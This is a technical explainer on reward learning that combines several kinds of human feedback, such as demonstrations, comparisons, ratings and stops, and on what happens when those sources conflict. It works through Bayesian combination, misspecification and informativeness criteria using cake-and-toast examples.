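# Combining several sources of reward information from human feedback, and what to ask when they conflict

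## Sources of reward information and why they conflict

In reward learning, an AI system works out what people want from evidence about them, instead of following a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. This evidence takes many forms, which often conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give an example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but in the past she has almost always picked cake. A system that learns from her words could conclude with great confidence that she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices could be just as confident that she wants cake.

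At least one of those conclusions rests on a bad assumption, and the evidence doesn't show which. Perhaps Alice only praised the toast to impress her friends, and the method that learns from language did not allow for that. Perhaps she does want to eat better but takes cake in moments of weakness, and the method that learns from choices treated every slice as a considered decision. Or the café may usually have been out of avocados, or her tastes may have changed. A household robot with one jar of flour left has to act before anyone knows which explanation is right.

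### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The setting is a sequential decision problem, in which a system acts over a series of steps and each action affects the situation it faces next. The problem is defined by the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the number of steps. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function assigns a score to each state, and the system tries to maximize its total score over time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, like many others, use rewards that are weighted sums of features, where a feature is a measurable fact about a state, such as how many cakes are on the table.

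Suppose a robot makes one dish each morning for two days, and each dish takes a jar of flour. Cakes fail one time in ten and toast never fails. Baking cake on both days produces, on average, 1.8 cakes, no toast and 2 empty jars. Making toast on both days produces no cakes, 2 servings of toast and 2 empty jars. These expected totals are the feature expectations of the two policies. A policy's score is the sum of its totals, each multiplied by a weight. If Alice's words suggest weights of 1 for a cake, 3 for toast and −0.5 for an empty jar, the cake policy scores 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and the toast policy scores 6 − 1 = 5. If her past choices suggest the reverse weights for cake and toast, the cake policy scores 4.4 and the toast policy scores 1.

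Feature expectations summarise behaviour, not the weights in a reward function. Doubling every weight doubles every score but changes no decision. Two sources can therefore differ in their weights and still lead to the same choice of what to make for breakfast. They can also lead to the same choice in one kitchen and different choices in another that has new options.

### What each source can show

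A reward source is any evidence about the reward that people want. Demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, provide a lot of information about the reward along the path the person took but little about the reward elsewhere. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) found this in *MAVRL* when they fitted reward functions to simulated feedback in a small grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's route but left it uncertain in large regions. People also demonstrate tasks badly. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this to the difficulty of steering a robot remotely, the number of ways its body can move, and the limits of human cognition.

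A correction, such as a push on a robot's arm, shows that the altered path is better than the original, but not the value of anything the two paths share. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A push away from the rug is evidence that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug. The push gives no information about the goal, because every path the person could have pushed the robot onto still ends there. A stop, when someone hits the off switch, shows that the behaviour had become unacceptable, but not what the robot should have done instead.

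Comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two behaviours, reveal an ordering but not all the trade-offs behind it, and each one gives little information. However, a comparison can involve any two behaviours, whereas a demonstration or a correction only gives information about alternatives with the same starting point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons across all possible behaviours narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections can. This result is an upper limit, because nobody answers that many questions in practice. Ratings place a behaviour on a scale but don't capture the strength of the preference, because the step from two stars to three need not equal the step from four to five. In the grid world of Baur and colleagues, ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information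 about the ground around it.

Stated wishes can cover situations that nobody has acted out, but people may answer dishonestly, and the phrasing of a question can change the answer, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out. Wishes also need interpreting. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction not to go into the water, as Jeon and colleagues note, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A hand-written reward specifies trade-offs in numbers, but it is reliable only for the situations its author considered.

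The least obvious source is the state in which people have left the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a room with a fragile vase in the middle. If people have been walking around the room and the vase is still whole, they probably care about it, even if nobody has said so. This source reveals what people have taken care to preserve or arrange, but not preferences their past behaviour never tested. When the researchers moved the vase far from the person's route, their method put a weight near zero on breaking it, and the robot broke it on the way to its goal.

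### From choices to rewards

To get from any of this to a reward function, one has to assume something about how behaviour arises from what people want. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational (the literature also says Boltzmann-rational): they tend to choose the better option, and the tendency grows with the difference in reward. The probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward:

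P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best option. If toast is worth one point more to Alice than cake, she picks toast 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

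Jeon and colleagues showed that most of the sources above fit this one formula if the modeller specifies which options the person had and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. Someone standing by an off switch can press it, which means the robot stays where it is for the rest of the episode, or leave it alone, which means the robot carries on. A demonstrator chooses from every path the robot could take. Nobody can list all those paths, so the modeller may specify the options incorrectly.

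Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour in the formula, so assuming the wrong β amounts to rescaling the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A careless person with strong preferences behaves the same way as a careful person with mild ones. Rewards learned from two sources may therefore be on different scales only because of a modeller's guess about carelessness. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that practitioners usually fix β at a constant, although human errors are systematic and vary with context. The model also overestimates what people know. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would need perfect estimates of what each option is worth to be noisily rational in the strict sense.

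The choice model gives the probability of a choice given a reward function, and Bayes' rule uses it to compute the probability of a reward function given the choice. It multiplies each candidate reward function's initial probability by the probability of the observed evidence under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting probability distribution over reward functions is called the posterior. For example, one candidate for Alice might rate cake one point above toast, and another might rate toast one point above cake. If both start at 50% and β = 1, the cake candidate rises to 73% after she picks cake once and to over 99% after she picks it five times in a row.

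The support of a distribution is the set of reward functions to which it gives nonzero probability. Both candidates are still in the support after five cakes. No amount of evidence can add a candidate that was missing at the start, such as one on which Alice wants cake only at weekends.

### Misspecification

Misspecification is a wrong assumption about how a source's evidence arises from what people want. In Alice's case, the calculation treats five slices of cake as five independent, considered choices. If she eats cake out of weakness, all five slices reflect the same weakness, and more data of this kind would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

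Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for temptation, in which a person values a treat more when it is close than when it is far away. They gave the model three episodes in which a simulated person ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

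Better models of people help, but nobody has the right one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the common models of how behaviour relates to preferences, including noisy rationality, are all misspecified because the true relationship is much more complex. Even a small error can do a lot of damage in practice. Baur and colleagues trained learners on a single simulated source with a wrong assumption about its noise, and in the worst case the learner kept a tenth of its normal performance.

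Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine what a person wants. Behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it. If Alice chooses cake, she may love cake and plan perfectly, or she may hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what would serve her. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, since the two are about equally simple. A system therefore needs extra assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and these cannot come from her choices alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them, so the result is no reason to give up on inferring preferences.

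### Hand-written rewards as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward function needs as much interpretation as the other sources of reward information. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer pictures lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward that works well there. If the robot then encounters lava, the reward assigns it no sensible value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight in. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives a more everyday example, in which designers write a self-driving car's reward with clear weather in mind and leave out that the car should slow down on wet roads.

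Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence that it worked in the environments its designer had in mind. Formally, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward rises exponentially with how well the resulting behaviour scores, by the designer's true standards, in those training environments:

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true weights × feature expectations of the resulting behaviour)

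Here β measures how good the designer is at the job. The training environment has no lava, so every policy has an expected lava total of zero, and the true weight on lava drops out because it is multiplied by that zero. A true reward that punishes lava explains the engineer's text exactly as well as one that ignores it. The posterior therefore keeps both, and a robot that plans cautiously goes around the lava.

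### Three origins of conflict

Some conflicts between sources come from noise in the feedback rather than from a bad model. People misread questions or click the wrong button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that people also produce noise when a form forces them to choose between options they cannot tell apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies smoothly across annotators (the people who supply the judgements), with no separate group of bad ones, so dismissing a few careless participants will not remove the noise.

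Other conflicts are between one person's own values. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. This is a normative conflict, in which two values support incompatible actions, and asking the smoker the same questions more carefully would not resolve it.

Feedback from different people can conflict even when each person is consistent. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose designers may need to set fixed safety limits that its users would rather adjust, and they call the question of how to aggregate preferences ethically an open problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong, because a request is ambiguous or because they hold different values.

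*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proposes separating random slips from lasting differences between people by asking some people the same question twice. If two different people disagree 40% of the time, and one person contradicts their own earlier answer 15% of the time, the 25-point gap reflects lasting differences. The method filters out only random slips, so it can't distinguish someone who makes the same mistake both times from someone with a different view.

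Different causes of conflict need different remedies. Averaging over more answers reduces random error, but averaging the smoker's answers, or those of two people who want different things, produces a compromise that perhaps nobody wants.

Researchers have taken four approaches to conflicts between sources. One treats every source as evidence of a single true reward and combines the evidence using Bayes' rule. A simpler approach adds the reward functions together, with weights that the designer chooses. A more cautious approach treats conflict as a sign of misspecification and widens the posterior, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with Multitask Inverse Reward Design. Their informativeness requirement is that where the sources lead to the same behaviour, the combined distribution should lead to it too. The last approach leaves the conflict open until someone with the authority to settle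 it does.

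## What it means for several sources to be informative

The literature gives two formal accounts of what several sources should achieve together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assess what a method does with the sources it has, and call the combined distribution informative if it keeps the behaviour on which the sources agree. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure the information in the sources themselves by how many wrong reward functions an ideal learner could use them to rule out.

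### Keeping what the sources agree on

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start with two reward functions, with weights w₁ and w₂, each learned from a different source or written by hand. Let F(w) be the feature expectations of the policy that maximizes the reward with weights w, and let Fᵢ(w) be the expected total of feature i alone. A combination method turns w₁ and w₂ into a distribution over weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want most reward functions in that distribution to preserve any behaviour that w₁ and w₂ share, and they formalize this in three strengths.

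The strong version treats every feature separately:

For every feature i: if Fᵢ(w₁) = Fᵢ(w₂), then Fᵢ(w) = Fᵢ(w₁) for every w in the support.

Suppose one reward leads a robot to bake two cakes and the other leads it to make two servings of toast, but both plans empty two jars of flour. Under the strong version, every reward in the combined distribution must then also lead the robot to empty exactly two jars.

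The medium version applies only when the two behaviours match on all features at once:

If F(w₁) = F(w₂), then F(w) = F(w₁) for every w in the support.

It demands nothing in the flour example, because the dishes differ.

The weak version uses recombined rewards, which are all the rewards one can make by taking each feature's weight from one source or the other. With three features there are up to eight of them, including the two originals. They matter because a source may have some weights right and others wrong. If the errors strike each feature independently and are rare, then wherever the two sources differ, one of them probably has the right weight, and the true reward is probably somewhere among the recombinations. The weak version is:

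If F(v) = F(w₁) for every recombined reward v, then F(w) = F(w₁) for every w in the support.

The strong version implies the medium one, which implies the weak one.

The medium and weak versions differ more than they seem to. Suppose a robot can either bake one cake, which empties one jar, or do nothing. One source gives a cake a weight of 1 and an empty jar −0.5. The other gives them 10 and −5. These are the same preferences on different scales, and both favour baking. But one recombined reward takes the cake weight of 1 from the first source and the jar weight of −5 from the second, so baking scores −4 and the robot does nothing. The weak version therefore requires nothing here, even though the sources agree completely. Putting both rewards on a common scale first would fix this case.

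### How a compromise can destroy an agreement

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a small example to separate the strong version from the medium one. A system must pick one of three options and stay with it. Reward 1 has weights (1, 0, 0) and reward 2 has weights (0, 1, 0).

| Option | Features | Score under reward 1 | Score under reward 2 | Score under the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
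| B | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Reward 1 leads to A and reward 2 leads to B, and the third feature equals 1 in both. The sum of the two rewards leads to C, which is a compromise on the first two features but loses what A and B had in common, because its third feature equals 0.

The problem also arises with unequal weights. If reward 1 has weight a and reward 2 has weight 1 − a, A scores a, B scores 1 − a, and C always scores 0.9. So C wins whenever a is between 0.1 and 0.9.

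Adding rewards satisfies the medium version, because a policy that is best under both rewards is also best under their sum. It fails the strong version, as this example shows. Of the seven methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared, only Multitask Inverse Reward Design satisfies the strong version.

The best reason to protect the third feature, even though both rewards give it a weight of zero, is the same as for the lava in inverse reward design. Suppose the third feature is a vase that is still standing. If people checked A and B and were happy with them, they had no reason to give the vase a weight, because neither option breaks it. Nobody has checked option C, which does break the vase.

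### Why a system needs agreement to act

The 2021 paper considers a system that must act while still uncertain about the reward but can learn more later. It should avoid actions that would leave it unable to pursue a reward that later turns out to be the true one. For example, flour baked into a cake can no longer be made into pasta. The paper's method therefore penalizes an action according to how much it lowers the highest total reward the system could still reach, averaged over the reward functions in the distribution.

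If the distribution over reward functions is very broad, a cautious robot does nothing, because some of the reward functions penalise cakes, others penalise toast, and inaction looks safest. The informativeness requirement prevents this by ruling out uncertainty that the sources give no reason for. In the cooking experiment, only one method failed even the weak version of this requirement, and with that method the robot would not bake a cake that both sources favoured.

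When the combined reward distribution preserves behavior that the sources agree on, the robot can ask fewer questions. If both sources lead a household robot to use soap when it washes dishes, every reward in the distribution does too, so the robot doesn't need to ask about soap.

The same feature makes the requirement dangerous when the sources share a mistake. Suppose the household owns a cast-iron pan that soap would damage, and neither source reflects this. Under the strong version, no reward in the support leads the robot to leave out the soap, and later complaints about the pan can't restore the right reward. The robot also wouldn't ask whether to use soap, since every candidate reward leads it to do so.

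Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more a method trusts the sources' agreement, the less it can withstand an error in that agreement. Another of their requirements, that all recombined rewards stay in the support, limits this trust. The strong version carries the most risk because it applies most often. The medium and weak versions need behaviour that matches on every feature, which the researchers expect to be uncommon in practice.

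They also asked for a softer version. Their wording requires agreement from "most" reward functions, but their formulas require it from every reward function in the support. This confines the distribution to a small subset of the possible rewards, while a system that learns by asking questions does better if every reward keeps some probability. One could, for example, require that 95% of the probability go to rewards that preserve the agreed behaviour. The robot would still use soap by default, but evidence about the pan could change that.

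All three versions are specific to one environment, because feature expectations depend on what is possible there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore say that when a reward has to work in a new environment, keeping the true reward in the distribution matters more than keeping the agreed behaviour.

### Ruling out wrong rewards

Skalse and colleagues consider a learner with unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. They treat a source as a function f that maps each reward function R to the data the source would produce in the long run if R were the true reward. For demonstrations, f(R) could be the person's policy. For comparisons, it could be how often the person picks each behaviour over each other one.

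If two reward functions produce the same data, a learner can't distinguish them, however much of that data it has. Reward functions therefore fall into groups that produce the same data from a given source. The learner can find the group that contains the true reward, but can't narrow it down further using that source alone.

This gives a way to rank sources. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂:

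f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if, whenever f fails to separate two rewards, g fails too. If the reverse does not also hold, f is strictly less ambiguous than g. The two sources are incomparable if each separates some pair of rewards that the other can't.

The same test shows whether a source suffices for a given use. A use is also a function of the reward, u(R), such as the best policy in a particular kitchen. The source suffices if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies u(R₁) = u(R₂). The learner may then act on any reward in the group, because they all lead to the same result. For example, a robot that only makes breakfast doesn't need to know what Alice thinks about vases.

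The ranking implies that noisy comparisons can be less ambiguous than perfect ones. If Alice is noisily rational with β = 1 and picks toast over cake 73% of the time, toast must be worth about one point more to her. If she never made mistakes, she would pick toast every time whether the gap was tiny or huge, and we could learn only the order from her choices. The order isn't always enough to decide what to do. For example, knowing that someone ranks cake above toast and toast above nothing doesn't settle whether to make toast or attempt a cake that may fail. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

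### Why two incomparable sources are better than one

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources X and Y are incomparable, the combined source (X, Y), which supplies the data from both, is strictly less ambiguous than either alone.

1. If two reward functions produce the same data under (X, Y), they produce the same data under X and the same data under Y. So (X, Y) is no more ambiguous than X or Y.
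2. Because X and Y are incomparable, there are two reward functions that produce the same data under X and different data under Y.
3. Those two reward functions produce different data under (X, Y). The combined source separates a pair that X can't, so it is strictly less ambiguous than X.
4. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that it is strictly less ambiguous than Y.

Suppose Alice prefers either cake or toast, and either cares about the vase or doesn't, which gives four candidates for her reward. Her breakfasts show which food she prefers, and the state of her living room shows whether she cares about the vase. Each source alone leaves two candidates, and together they leave one. If one source ruled out every candidate that the other did, adding the other would rule out nothing further in the long run, though it might speed up learning.

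Skalse and colleagues give a more technical pair of incomparable sources. One source gives the expected future score of each action in each state, and the other gives the total score of each complete episode. If baking fails one time in ten, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has an expected score of 0.9. A reward of 0.9 regardless of the outcome has the same expected score, so the first source can't distinguish the two rewards. The second source can, because an episode where baking fails totals 0 under one reward and 0.9 under the other. But episode totals don't show when in the episode the reward arrives. A bonus for making dough that is taken back when the dough goes into the oven doesn't change any total, but it changes the expected future score of a robot that already has dough.

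Despite the theorem, Skalse and colleagues caution that adding a second source may help little in practice, because most sources appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity within a fixed environment. This does not matter much if the system stays in that environment, where many common sources suffice to find the best policy.

The ambiguity between rewards that fit the same data matters a great deal if the environment changes. A third reward fits the expected scores in the baking example equally well: −8 for a successful cake and 81 for a failed one, because 0.9 × −8 + 0.1 × 81 = 0.9. In a kitchen with a worse oven, where half of all cakes fail, this reward gives baking an expected score of 36.5, while the reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives it 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a source's data depend only on such expected scores, the rewards that fit the data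 can give any expected score to an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof needs rewards that can depend on how an action turns out. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

Sources seem to complement each other more when data is limited. In the grid world of Baur and colleagues, comparisons covered more ground than demonstrations, but they sometimes led the learner to assign high rewards to places the agent just passed through often. A learner trained on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together closely reconstructed the original reward. This is consistent with the caution about similar ambiguity, which concerns what remains after unlimited data. In a small dataset, each source leaves gaps that more data of the same kind might eventually have filled.

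### Measuring the ambiguity that remains

The test for whether a source suffices is pass or fail. For example, two candidate reward functions might remain after all the evidence. One gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 0.95, 1 and 0. They favour different actions, so the source fails the test. But a system that takes the first action loses at most 0.05, whichever candidate is right.

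Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace the test with a measurement. Every piece of feedback allows a certain set of reward functions, and several pieces together allow only those that are in all the sets. For a given use, each possible output x has a loss under each remaining reward function r. The system chooses the output whose worst loss is smallest, and the size of that loss is the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use:

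uninformativeness = minimum over x of [maximum over r of loss(r, x)]

A simulation illustrates this with a person who cares about three kinds of object along a road. The goal is to estimate how strongly the person prefers a policy of always steering right over one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, the rewards that haven't been ruled out allow any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The method picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which policy the person prefers.

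Guarding against the worst case can make a system too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a system that must act in a new environment without more data. They propose averaging the remaining reward functions, within bounds, and acting on the average. Because a policy's expected score is linear in the reward, the policy that maximizes the average reward also has the highest average score across those functions. The result depends on how much weight each reward function gets. They show that the obvious choice, counting every reward within a fixed range equally, favours some policies over others before any evidence comes in. Their method removes that bias.

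### Learning from several environments

Skalse and colleagues suggested that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity that sources share within one, and recent work has developed this idea. In the earlier example, a robot has to make one dish each morning for two days. Every plan empties two jars, so the weight on an empty jar changes every plan's score by the same amount, and no feedback from that kitchen can reveal it. In a kitchen where the robot may also skip a meal, plans can empty different numbers of jars, so feedback can reveal the weight.

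*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves a general version. If behaviours in a second environment can differ in their feature totals in a direction that no combination of differences in the first environment can produce, one can change the true reward along the part of that direction missing from the first environment. This changes no comparison in the first environment, so even unlimited feedback there would not expose the error. A large enough change reverses a comparison in the second environment.

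The paper also describes a teaching method that first chooses environments that reveal different facts about the reward, then chooses feedback within them. The researchers tried it on 50 layouts of a grid world and 50 of a world with lava, holding back a fifth of the layouts for testing. On the unseen layouts, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in the grid world for every type of feedback, and close to optimal behaviour in the lava world. Feedback drawn at random with the same budget did worse. On average, the method needed only between 4.3 layouts, for demonstrations in the grid world, and 12, for stops in the lava world. These results are close to a best case, because the teacher knows the true reward and never makes a mistake.

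How informative a source is also depends on the type of feedback. Comparisons are best with unlimited queries, but with only five queries in one environment, demonstrations left the least ambiguity about the reward. A single demonstration is evidence against every alternative the person could have chosen along the way.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses where to ask for demonstrations without knowing the reward. It cycles through the available environments until it has a usable estimate, then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information to what it already has. The error on the available environments is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. If the demonstrator is slightly less rational than the model assumes, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.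 In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

### Where the two meanings part

Most of this work on ambiguity assumes correct models. With correct models and unlimited data, sources can't conflict, because the true reward function produced all the data and so fits all of it. The theorem on combined sources therefore gives no guidance when Alice's words and choices conflict. Ruling out reward functions can even be misleading. Suppose a system takes her words to mean that toast is at least as good as cake, and her choices to mean that cake is at least as good as toast. The only reward functions left are those on which she is indifferent between the two, though neither source suggested indifference.

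The informativeness requirement is meant for cases where at least one source is expected to be wrong. It doesn't call for shrinking the set of candidate rewards as far as possible, since that could remove the true reward.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse ambiguity and faulty models in one framework. For each standard model of human behaviour, they work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from that model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Their conditions apply when behaviour is the only source, and do not cover how the errors of several sources combine.

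The three-option example shows that the two meanings can favour different actions. Suppose that either reward 1 or reward 2 is exactly right, with even odds. Choosing A or B risks a loss of 1, while C loses 0.1 in either case. Both the worst-case rule and simple averaging therefore pick C, which the strong version of the informativeness requirement rules out. C is the better choice if the two zeros for the third feature mean that the vase doesn't matter. But the zeros may mean only that nobody thought about the vase, which could then have some unknown value t. In that case, A and B are worth 0.5 + t on average and C is worth 0.9, so C is the wrong choice if t is more than 0.4.

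## First view, treat every source as evidence of one reward

The first approach assumes that a single true reward function lies behind everything people say and do. It treats each source as a noisy observation of that reward, like one of two thermometers measuring the temperature of the same room. It keeps all the evidence and weighs it using probability theory. When sources conflict, the model of each source determines how large an error in that source is plausible.

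With this approach, nobody has to decide by hand how many ratings are worth one demonstration. Each source has a model of how it makes errors, and a source modeled as making fewer errors gets more influence. If the models and the initial probabilities are right, no other way of using the same evidence does better on average. But the result depends heavily on those models, and a wrong one can give a source too much or too little influence.

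### The product rule

Let D₁ and D₂ be the data from two sources and R a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule gives:

P(R | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₁, D₂ | R) × P(R)

The middle term always splits into two factors:

P(D₁, D₂ | R) = P(D₁ | R) × P(D₂ | D₁, R)

Now assume that the sources are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew the true reward, seeing D₁ would be no help in predicting D₂. D₁ then drops out of the last factor, which leaves the product rule:

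P(R | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₁ | R) × P(D₂ | R) × P(R)

P(D₁ | R), as a function of R, is the likelihood of the first source. A third source adds a third likelihood, and the order of the sources doesn't matter.

In the earlier example, Alice rates either cake or toast one point higher, and the two candidates start with even odds. Under the noisily rational model, each choice multiplies the odds of the matching candidate by e^β. If Alice chooses cake three times at β = 1, the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, for cake. One statement in favour of toast at β = 2 divides those odds by e², or about 7.4, which leaves 2.7 to 1 for cake, a probability of 73%. If her statements deserved a β of 4, the same evidence would favour toast by 2.7 to 1.

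Conditional independence allows the sources to be related through the reward, but not through their errors. It fails if Alice praises toast to impress her friends and then orders it in front of them for the same reason, because the product rule counts that one motive as two separate pieces of evidence about her reward.

### Feedback as a choice

The product rule requires a likelihood for every source. The reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues gives a way to construct one. The modeller specifies the set of options the person had and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The modeller then applies the noisily rational model to the average reward of that behaviour.

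For a comparison this is simple. The options are the two paths on show, and each path stands for itself.

An instruction requires an extra step because a sentence has no reward of its own. The options are the instructions the person could have given, and the grounding function maps each one to all the paths that comply with it, treated as equally likely. Suppose there are four paths to the goal and two of them cross the rug. For someone who values a path around the rug at 2 and a path across it at 0, "avoid the rug" is worth 2, while "go to the goal" is worth 1 on average. If those are the only two instructions available and β = 1, this person says "avoid the rug" 73% of the time, while someone who doesn't mind the rug says it 50% of the time. Hearing the instruction therefore multiplies the odds that the person minds the rug by about 1.5.

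The literal reading of a source can be wrong. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. In their framework, a punishment therefore means that the expected path was better than the actual one, and gives little information about the absolute value of either. They also point out that people choose which type of feedback to give. If someone hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm, that choice is further evidence about how bad the behaviour was.

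Combining sources then means multiplying these choice probabilities, with a separate β for each source. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of good states. The models of people used in this framework can still be wrong, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

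### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

An early and influential use of the product rule combined just two sources. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues had a robot start from demonstrations, which give a rough picture of the whole reward, and then ask for comparisons to settle the details. A comparison between two paths provides at most one bit of information, so the robot would need many of them without the demonstrations.

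Collecting demonstrations before asking questions provably yields at least as much information as the reverse order, provided people demonstrate in a noisily rational way. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the robot doesn't control what it shows. But the robot chooses its questions, and it can choose better ones if demonstrations have already given it some idea of the reward.

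In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a task with a Fetch robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, which is hard to steer, starting from three was worse than starting from one, though still better than none. The extra demonstrations were poor and made the robot more confident in the wrong region.

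Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot trained with both sources did the task better, and they preferred that system. They did not find it easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not reach for its goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

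### Four kinds of feedback in one model

MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, is the most complete recent version of this approach. It learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, each with its own likelihood.

Under the noisily rational model, a comparison is a choice between two short stretches of behaviour, and a demonstration is a series of choices of single actions. In a demonstration, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the best total reward still achievable after taking it.

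For ratings, the model places cutpoints on the reward scale. A stretch of behaviour gets two stars if its reward, plus random error in judgement, falls between the first and second cutpoints. If the cutpoints are 0 and 3 and the true reward is 1.5, the probability of two stars is 64%, and the probabilities of one star and three stars are 18% each. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced.

A stop becomes more likely as mistakes accumulate. The shortfall of an action is the difference between the best total reward available and the best total still available after that action. At each step:

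P(stop now) = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

Older mistakes count for less. λ measures how unforgiving the person is. With λ = 1, an accumulated shortfall of 0.5 leads to a stop 39% of the time, and one of 2 does so 86% of the time.

All four likelihoods depend on one shared reward encoder, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward. During training, the method draws rewards from these distributions and measures how well they explain each kind of feedback. A second network estimates the long-run value of actions, which the models for demonstrations and stops need. The training objective combines the log-likelihoods of the four sources with a penalty for moving away from the initial distribution and a term that keeps the two networks consistent.

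Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to set weights between sources by hand. It does remove explicit weights, but the noise settings (β, the cutpoints and λ) have much the same effect, and someone still has to choose or infer them. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues combined an inferred reward with a hand-written one, they noticed that widening the initial distribution over the inferred reward had the same effect as lowering the weight on the hand-written one. The MAVRL objective, as printed, also averages the log-likelihood within each source, whereas the product rule would sum it over all observations. If the method works as printed, a source does not gain influence by supplying more data.

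### What combining the four sources achieved

The researchers simulated all the feedback in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. In each grid world, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. In each control task, it received 4 to 32 demonstrations, 256 comparisons, 256 ratings and either 64 or 256 stops. The researchers trained a policy on the learned reward and scored that policy by the true reward. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

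| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
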